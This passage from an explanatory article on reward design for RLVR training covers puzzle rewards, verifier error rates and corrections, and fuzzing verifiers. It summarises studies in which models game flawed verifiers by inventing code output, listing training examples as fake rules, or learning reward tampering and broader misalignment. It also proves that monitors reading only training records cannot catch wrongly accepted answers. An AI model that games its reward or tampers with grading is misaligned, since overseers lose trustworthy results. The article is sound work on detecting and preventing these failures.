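Chambon and colleagues found a similar result when they sought programs that were both correct and fast compared with human solutions. Giving correct programs a larger reward for shorter running times raised the share that were correct and in the fastest 30 per cent from 9.3 to 10.9 per cent, but the share that were correct at all fell from 46.9 to 43.1 per cent. Their best set-up ranked each program against human solutions and used the top 30 per cent as the threshold for reward. This raised the share that were both correct and in the fastest 30 per cent to 19.1 per cent without reducing the share that were correct. A demanding threshold can thus work better than a smooth reward, even though it leaves more groups without a signal.

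Partial credit sometimes makes little difference. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a small model to answer questions with the help of tools, once with credit only for exact answers and once with credit for words that overlap with the correct answer. The two versions averaged 48.0 and 48.2 per cent when graded on exact answers.

None of these experiments compared exact with partial credit on shortest-path puzzles, so any advice for such puzzles is partly a guess. A sensible starting point is to give full reward to every optimal route, much less to other legal routes, and nothing to illegal ones. Because dynamic programming supplies the optimum, the verifier can compare each route with it instead of treating the best of eight attempts as the winner. It can also give two optimal routes full reward each, where a ranking would split the reward between them. If the model can already solve some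 of the puzzles, exact grading provides a training signal and is simpler. In either case, the developer should track the share of optimal routes during training, since the average reward can rise while that share stays flat.

### A small reward for format

Many developers also give a small reward for putting the answer in the right place. In the experiments by Stojanovski and colleagues, a correct answer earns 1.0 and the right format earns 0.2. The reward rose sharply at the start of training, partly because the models were learning the format, so the reward curve overstates early progress at solving puzzles. The paper's results tables leave out the format reward.

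Dividing by the standard deviation can give a format bonus of 0.2 the same advantage as a correct answer. If all eight attempts are wrong and only one has the right format, the rewards are 0.2 and seven zeros. The formatted attempt then has an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it alone had solved the puzzle. Without the division, its advantage would be 0.175, compared with 0.875 for a lone correct answer.

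A format bonus can be useful early in training, because a verifier cannot reward a correct route that it cannot find in the response. Once every attempt has the right format, the bonus raises all the rewards equally and has no further effect. But if the model meets a long run of puzzles it cannot solve while its format still varies, it learns only the format.

In *Forge*, an answer in the right format scores 2 points more than one in the wrong format, while the best legal solution scores less than 1 point more than the worst. Format therefore affects the reward more than route quality does in any group where the format varies.

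### Does practice on puzzles help with anything else?

Developers who train a model on puzzles usually hope to improve its general reasoning. Li and colleagues tested their model on five benchmarks unrelated to the ten tasks, and its average score rose from 50.4 to 53.6. It gained 1.2 points on logic, 2.2 and 2.1 on the two mathematics tests, 4.1 on science questions and 6.1 on following instructions. The format reward may have contributed to the largest gain, since it rewards the model for following an instruction.

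The 4.1-point gain in science is less impressive than it looks, because the test, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions and the gain amounts to about eight of them. In the same paper, changing only the order of the training problems raised the score of a version trained with a different algorithm from 30.8 to 38.9.

The type of training made a large difference. The model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions fell to an average of 38.4, twelve points below where it started. The model trained with binary reward rose only to 51.1, so rewarding solution quality seems to have helped beyond the puzzles. Training on ordinary mathematics problems gave 53.9, about the same as training on the puzzles, and training on both gave 54.2.

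Li and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the variety of tasks drives this transfer. Training on three tasks gave an average of 53.0, and the best run on the travelling salesman problem alone gave 52.9, so the other tasks added only 0.1 points.

Zeng and colleagues provide stronger evidence that variety helps. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and tested each on 50 environments not used in its training. More training environments consistently gave better results. The 16-environment set includes ShortestPath. A single environment can generate endless puzzles, so the benefit came from new kinds of puzzle rather than more puzzles.

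Transfer also depends on the model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models of similar size on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved by 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B by only 1.1. On GSM8K, an easier set, both improved by 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Qwen's large gain on MATH may partly come from memorised problems, since Wu and colleagues found signs that benchmark problems had leaked into Qwen2.5's training data.

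In the same library, training on one kind of puzzle had larger effects on other kinds. Training Qwen2.5-3B on algorithmic tasks raised its score on algebra puzzles from 24 to 53 per cent and on geometry from 1 to 23 per cent. The 1 per cent starting score suggests that the model may initially have had trouble with the answer format as well as the geometry. Training on logic raised its score on graph puzzles, the category closest to path-finding, from 20 to 29 per cent. Training on algebra and training on games each lowered its score by about two points on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text.

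The shape of the reward may also affect how well training transfers to other tasks. Lin and colleagues gave their models ordinary programming tests, where a program either passes or fails. With winner-heavy ranks, Qwen3-8B improved by an average of 2.4 points across three such tests, while the other rewards produced little or no improvement. Lin and colleagues present this as evidence that raw scores fail to transfer, but the results for GLM-Z1-9B are less clear. That model gained 4.1 points on one of the tests when trained on raw scores, compared with 5.5 with winner-heavy ranks.

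## What does a model learn when the verifier is wrong?

Training makes rewarded answers more likely, whether or not they are correct. The effect of a verifier's errors depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce the answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. This is why a verifier that makes few errors at first can ruin the model, even though some that make many errors only slow its learning.

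*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random verifier errors from systematic ones. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, as when a verifier rejects one correct answer in ten by chance. It is *systematic* if its probability depends on something else about the puzzle or the answer, such as the answer's format, as when a verifier rejects every total written as a word.

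### Random errors

Suppose a verifier for the grid in the running example randomly rejects 20 per cent of correct answers and accepts 10 per cent of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one earns 0.1. Correct answers still earn more, but the difference is 0.7 instead of 1.

On average, a correct answer earns 1 − FP − FN more reward than a wrong one, where FP and FN are the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. This is also the slope that relates observed accuracy to true accuracy on a benchmark. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference matters. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information about correctness. If it is negative, wrong answers earn more than correct ones and training makes the model worse. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that the sign of the difference determines whether the model improves, and that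 noise mostly changes how fast it does so.

False positives seem to do more harm than false negatives, which the number does not capture. Gupta and Joshi describe the paper's own test on code generation, in which the difference was 0.3 in both noisy runs. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier.

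Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, with unit tests as the verifier. For a random share of problems, they inverted the test results for the whole group of attempts. When they inverted up to 20 per cent of groups, the model's average score on new problems stayed within 1 point of its score after training without inversions. At 30 per cent it stayed within about 2 points, and at 40 per cent it dropped substantially. There were only 90 new problems, and the confidence interval at 20 per cent includes a loss of 2.9 points.

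With a 10 per cent error rate, inverting the rewards of single attempts did more damage than inverting those of whole groups. The best scores were 0.864 and 0.891 respectively, compared with 0.900 for clean training. The 0.864 comes from only two runs, but GRPO's arithmetic suggests a reason for the gap. If all eight attempts at a grid fail and the verifier inverts the whole group, the attempts still share one reward and every advantage stays at zero. If it inverts each attempt independently with a 10 per cent chance, 57 per cent of such groups end up with mixed rewards. A lone false positive then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone real success would get.

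Models also differ in how many wrong rewards they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on a mathematics benchmark after training with inverted rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, compared with 76 per cent after training with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were inverted on 30 per cent of the questions, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

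More computing power may not make up for the loss either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models, trained on school mathematics with noisy rewards. The gap in accuracy persisted as the number of attempts per problem increased. In theory, random errors may only delay learning, but a developer with a fixed budget can end up with a worse model.

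### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows how often the verifier errs, the training program can allow for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two such corrections. The first adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average. For a reward of 0 or 1, the adjusted value is

(reward − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

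With the error rates in the example above, an accepted answer counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. Correct answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0. A poor verifier makes the result noisy, as it does when the same correction is applied to benchmark scores. The program has to apply the correction after GRPO rescales the rewards, because the rescaling would otherwise cancel it.

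The second correction needs only the false-negative rate. The program can estimate this rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers.

The second correction helped much more with artificial errors than with real ones. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had made the verifier reject certain formats, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities that the training did not target. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

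Both corrections assume that the chance of a grading error depends only on whether the answer is correct. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the wrong reference answers were mistakes the model tended to make, and the second correction failed even with the true error rates.

### When the errors follow a pattern

Suppose the prompt for the running grid includes the starting cell in the total, but the solver leaves it out, so the reference answer is 9 instead of 11. Seven of eight attempts correctly answer 11, and the eighth omits the starting cell and answers 9. The verifier rewards only the eighth, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct answer gets −0.38.

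Leaving out the starting cell is rewarded on every grid, because the verifier's bug lowers each reference total by the number in that cell. After enough grids, the model leaves the cell out every time. Its training reward is then nearly perfect, even though all its totals are wrong. The model learns this error only if it occasionally makes it to begin with. Otherwise, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing.

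A value match causes a less obvious problem because it rewards a correct total even when the model has found no route that produces it. Its error rates still look excellent, since it accepts every correct total and, at first, few wrong replies. Suppose that, on a 10-by-10 grid, a model finds the optimum 5 per cent of the time by comparing routes and names the right total 10 per cent of the time by estimating from the usual totals for such grids. Estimating is rewarded twice as often, so training favours it, although comparing routes has far more room to improve. A path check would not reward the estimates.

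Egashira and colleagues measured such effects by adding errors to an otherwise exact verifier. The task, from Reasoning Gym, was to compute sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps each, at a difficulty where both models started at about 20 per cent accuracy and reached about 90 per cent with a correct verifier.

| Error added to the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
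|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower progress, with similar final accuracy in most runs |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common mathematical format | Slower progress, until the model dropped the format |
| Rejects every answer in English | Much slower progress |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Levelled off below clean training |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Levelled off, at 64.3 per cent in one run |
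| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed, to 0.6 per cent in one run |

Gupta and Joshi give the figures for the last two rows and put the clean run at 85.6 per cent.

False negatives did little lasting harm here, even when the verifier rejected nearly everything at first. Qwen got around the ban on English by answering in Chinese, and OLMo found text that the language detector misclassified. Both then learned arithmetic. A verifier that rejected every answer to one type of question would be different, because no change of style could earn a reward.

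The two keywords had such different effects because the model learned a different habit with each. A model that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start of an ordinary, mostly correct solution, while one that learned to write "python" wrote code it could not run and then invented the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with *conditional advantage*, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, computed using the correct verifier. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. Common triggers led to collapse when the value was negative and to levelling off when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear, because correct answers earned rewards too and crowded them out. The missing starting cell is worse than any of these keyword triggers in that it also takes the reward away from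 correct answers, so nothing competes with the mistake.

Of two verifiers tested, the one that made fewer mistakes at the start produced worse models. It accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, while the other accepted them on both sides. The one-sided errors probably pushed the models' answers steadily in one direction. A path verifier that accepts any reported total at or below the reference has the same fault.

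The researchers also tried occasionally switching to the correct verifier. When they used it on one step in ten, the model's progress was delayed instead of levelling off. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it on every second step, and even then the model usually kept writing the trigger.

### A real verifier with gaps

Egashira and colleagues chose errors that a model could easily exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors already present in a widely used set of Python problems, whose tests let some wrong programs pass. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the questions and thresholds before collecting the data.

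Half of the runs computed rewards from the original tests, about three per problem. The other half used about 105 extra tests per problem, which a later project had generated. Both groups used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 problems, with five random seeds and 400 training steps.

The loose tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but barely affected what the models could do. On 292 new problems, which Zhang graded with the extra tests, the models trained on strict tests scored 0.20 points higher than those trained on loose tests. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance.

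In the runs with loose tests, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Zhang examined all of them and found that about 48 per cent were wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test or a time limit. The first version of the audit put the figure at 69 per cent, but it fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests.

But the models did not learn to exploit these gaps. About 15 per cent of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests at both the start and the end of training. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang then trained two other model families for 800 steps and again found no increase, though only one of these experiments was sensitive enough to be convincing.

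This probably differs from the "python" result because each wrong program passed the tests of only one problem, while the keyword was rewarded on every sum, so a single habit was enough. A solver that omits the starting cell is like the keyword, because one habit is rewarded on every grid. A wrong answer key for one puzzle in a fixed collection is like the gaps in Zhang's tests and should do much less harm. However, all of Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find habits that these missed.

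### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

Larger models have learned such a habit. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule separating the eastbound trains from the westbound ones. In a tiny version of the puzzle, train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so "train 0 goes east" also passed.

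To tell the two apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties, then rechecked the same answer. The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because train 0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial model without seeing its reasoning.

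The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with RLVR, produced shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which the paper classes as not trained this way, produced none. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder levels. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some answers presented the list as a rule whose condition named individual cars.

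These models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues got better evidence by training two copies of the same model, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that also required the answer to remain correct after renaming. In the first copy, a gap between the results of the two checks appeared partway through training and kept growing, while in the second it stayed close to zero.

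All of this comes from one family of puzzles. A path-optimisation task that asks for a route through one grid is safe from this shortcut, because the route is the whole answer. But if the task asked for a program that solves such grids, and the verifier ran it only on the grids in the prompt, the shortcut would work, because a program that simply stored the answers to those grids would pass.

### Why reward can rise while correctness falls

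In all these cases the training reward looked healthy. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. They divide a model's answers into correct ones, wrongly accepted ones and rejected ones, and assume for simplicity that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and let *q* be the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

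correctness = p × (1 − q)

The average reward is *p*, the share of answers the verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If it accepts 40 per cent of answers at first and a quarter of those are wrong, 30 per cent of all answers are correct. If it later accepts 60 per cent and three-fifths of those are wrong, only 24 per cent are correct, although the reward has risen by 20 percentage points.

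At any moment in training, correctness falls if

p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers get worse, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. At the starting point in the example, correctness falls if *q* rises by more than about 1.9 points for each point that *p* rises.

Whether *q* rises depends partly on its starting value. In the simplest case, the model has one possible answer of each type. Each update then reinforces the two accepted answers in proportion to how often the model already gives them, so the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other.

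Real models are more complicated, because making one answer more likely also affects similar answers. For instance, learning to finish every grid puzzle with a plausible total might make guesses more likely without doing as much for careful solutions. Moya and colleagues call this effect *leakage*, and it can also favour correct answers. In a small simulation, correctness fell throughout when 50 per cent of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30 per cent were wrong at the start, and rose throughout when 10 per cent were.

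### Why training records cannot settle the question

Moya and colleagues prove that the records of a training run, such as the prompts, replies, rewards and updates, are not enough on their own to spot wrongly accepted answers.

The proof compares two possible worlds that have the same verifier, the same model and all the same random choices. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, while in the other, some accepted answers are wrong.

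The model starts by giving the same reply to the same puzzle in both worlds. The verifier gives the same reward, so the training program makes the same update and the model's next reply is also the same. This repeats until the end of the run, so the two sets of records are identical. A monitor that reads only the records must therefore raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, and it will be wrong in one of them.

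The same reasoning rules out an automatic repair that uses only the records. Identical records can arise in two cases, with the accepted answers that are correct in the first being wrong in the second. A change that removes wrong answers in the first case would then remove correct answers in the second.

The proof applies to a monitor whose only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts. Someone who knows the puzzle's rules could still detect the problem by reading the saved replies and tracing the routes.

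Moya and colleagues use such information in their remedy. An *audit* reveals whether a particular accepted answer is really correct. Each training update then includes a push against the wrong answers that the audits have found. Before applying this push, the program removes the part of it that would change how fast the verifier's overall acceptance rate grows. Any probability that the push takes from wrongly accepted answers therefore goes to correct ones. The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

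- The verifier never rejects a correct answer.
- The audits are accurate and cover every wrongly accepted answer that the model gives during training.
- The push is strong enough to outweigh the verifier's pull towards wrong answers.
- The verifier does not change, and each update follows the exact average effect of the rewards, not an estimate from a few attempts.

Real training breaks the last assumption and usually the second, so Moya and colleagues also tested the method on a small language model. The model had to replace a string of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After training with ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of answers, but only 2.2 per cent of answers were correct. With the remedy, correctness reached 97.2 per cent when the audits covered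 every accepted answer, and 95.2 per cent when they covered a random quarter.

The researchers designed this task to encourage the shortcut and had already shown the model examples of it, so the collapse does not indicate how often such failures occur. The partial-audit result is more useful because it suggests that a modest number of checks can be enough. For a path puzzle, a program can audit every answer by tracing its route, so the developer might as well use that check as the verifier. Auditing a sample makes more sense when a person has to do each check.

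### When random rewards seem to work

Surprisingly, meaningless rewards sometimes appear to improve a model. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. With random rewards, correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average, so the formula for random errors predicts no learning.

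Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same treatment, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on a newer competition. Later studies disagree about the cause:

- Shao and colleagues pointed to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token. They argued that it strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, which for Qwen was a useful habit of reasoning in code-like steps.
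- Wu and colleagues, whose warning about leaked benchmarks came up earlier, pointed to memorisation. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 per cent. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Another group argued that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that the model's strength is what counts. They found gains on models outside the Qwen family as well.

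Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies used different prompts, settings and models.

Rewards can also be less wrong than they seem. Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), replaced reference answers with the model's own apparent mistakes and found that 16.4 per cent of them were correct. Wrong reference answers lowered the model's score by 1.5 points on average when they made up a tenth of the data, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

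A developer who trains a model on path puzzles can check whether the verifier caused its improvement by training a second model with random rewards and testing both on freshly generated grids. If the second model improves as much as the first, little of the gain came from the verifier.

### Does reward hacking spread?

A model that learns to exploit one verifier may also misbehave on other tasks. Moya and colleagues cite two studies of this. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that learned exploits can lead to *reward tampering*, in which a model interferes with the process that computes its reward. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) found that learned exploits can lead to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour outside the original task that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

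Models can also learn to cheat from training examples. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which six models first learned from worked solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. During later reinforcement learning, two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Removing the dishonest solutions beforehand prevented this.

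It is much less clear whether ordinary verifier errors have such effects. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the leaky-test experiment look like honest attempts, and suggests that the sense of cheating may be what makes hacking spread. If a model leaves out the starting cell because the solver did, it has learned a wrong convention, but these studies give no evidence that this would make it deceptive. Nobody seems to have tested this on path puzzles.

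### Testing the verifier before training

Training can turn a small bug in the verifier into a habit in the model, so it is worth trying to break the verifier first. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many generated inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* fuzzes verifiers. Its program generates answers already known to be correct or incorrect, gives each one to a loose verifier and a stricter one, and records where their results differ.

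The loose verifiers contained deliberate but realistic bugs, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a reply. They accepted 83 per cent of the wrong answers in mathematics, 87 per cent of the wrong commands to software tools and 56 per cent of the wrong programs. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 23 per cent, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero on the generated cases.

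The bugs were also easy to find by trial and error. A simple search that used only the rewards as feedback found a wrong answer that the verifier accepted within two tries in 94 of 100 mathematics trials, and within four tries in all of them. The search chose from a fixed pool of prepared answers, and the experiments did not train a language model, so these figures do not measure how fast a real model would learn to exploit the bugs.

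In the paper's test of two existing mathematics checkers, the stricter one accepted all 40 correct replies out of 100 and no wrong ones. The looser one accepted the same 40 and ten wrong ones. Stricter checking can reject good answers, but it rejected none in this test.

Test cases can also be made by altering a reference solution. The verifier for Gaia2, a benchmark for AI agents, was tested this way. On the running example's grid, replacing one optimal route with the other should leave the verdict unchanged, and replacing it with the route of 13 should change the verdict from accept to reject. The test program should not use the verifier's solver, because an error in that solver, such as leaving out the starting cell, would then go undetected.

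The shortcut programs that help a developer interpret a benchmark score are useful here too. If one of them earns more reward than the untrained model, for example by always answering with the typical total for a grid of that size, the reward strongly favours learning that shortcut.

All these methods require someone to anticipate the right kind of mistake. Zhang's audit avoids this by using the model's own answers. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the model and looked for any that passed the loose tests but failed the extra ones. On the problems the audit flagged, 46 per cent of the rewards during training went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2 per cent on the others. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 problems would have removed about half of these false positives.

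A verifier that passes every test before training can still fail later, because the model's answers change. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a strong model's. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. For a path puzzle graded by matching the total, a developer could also ask the model for its route on a few hundred grids at each point, and count how many of the accepted totals come from a legal route.
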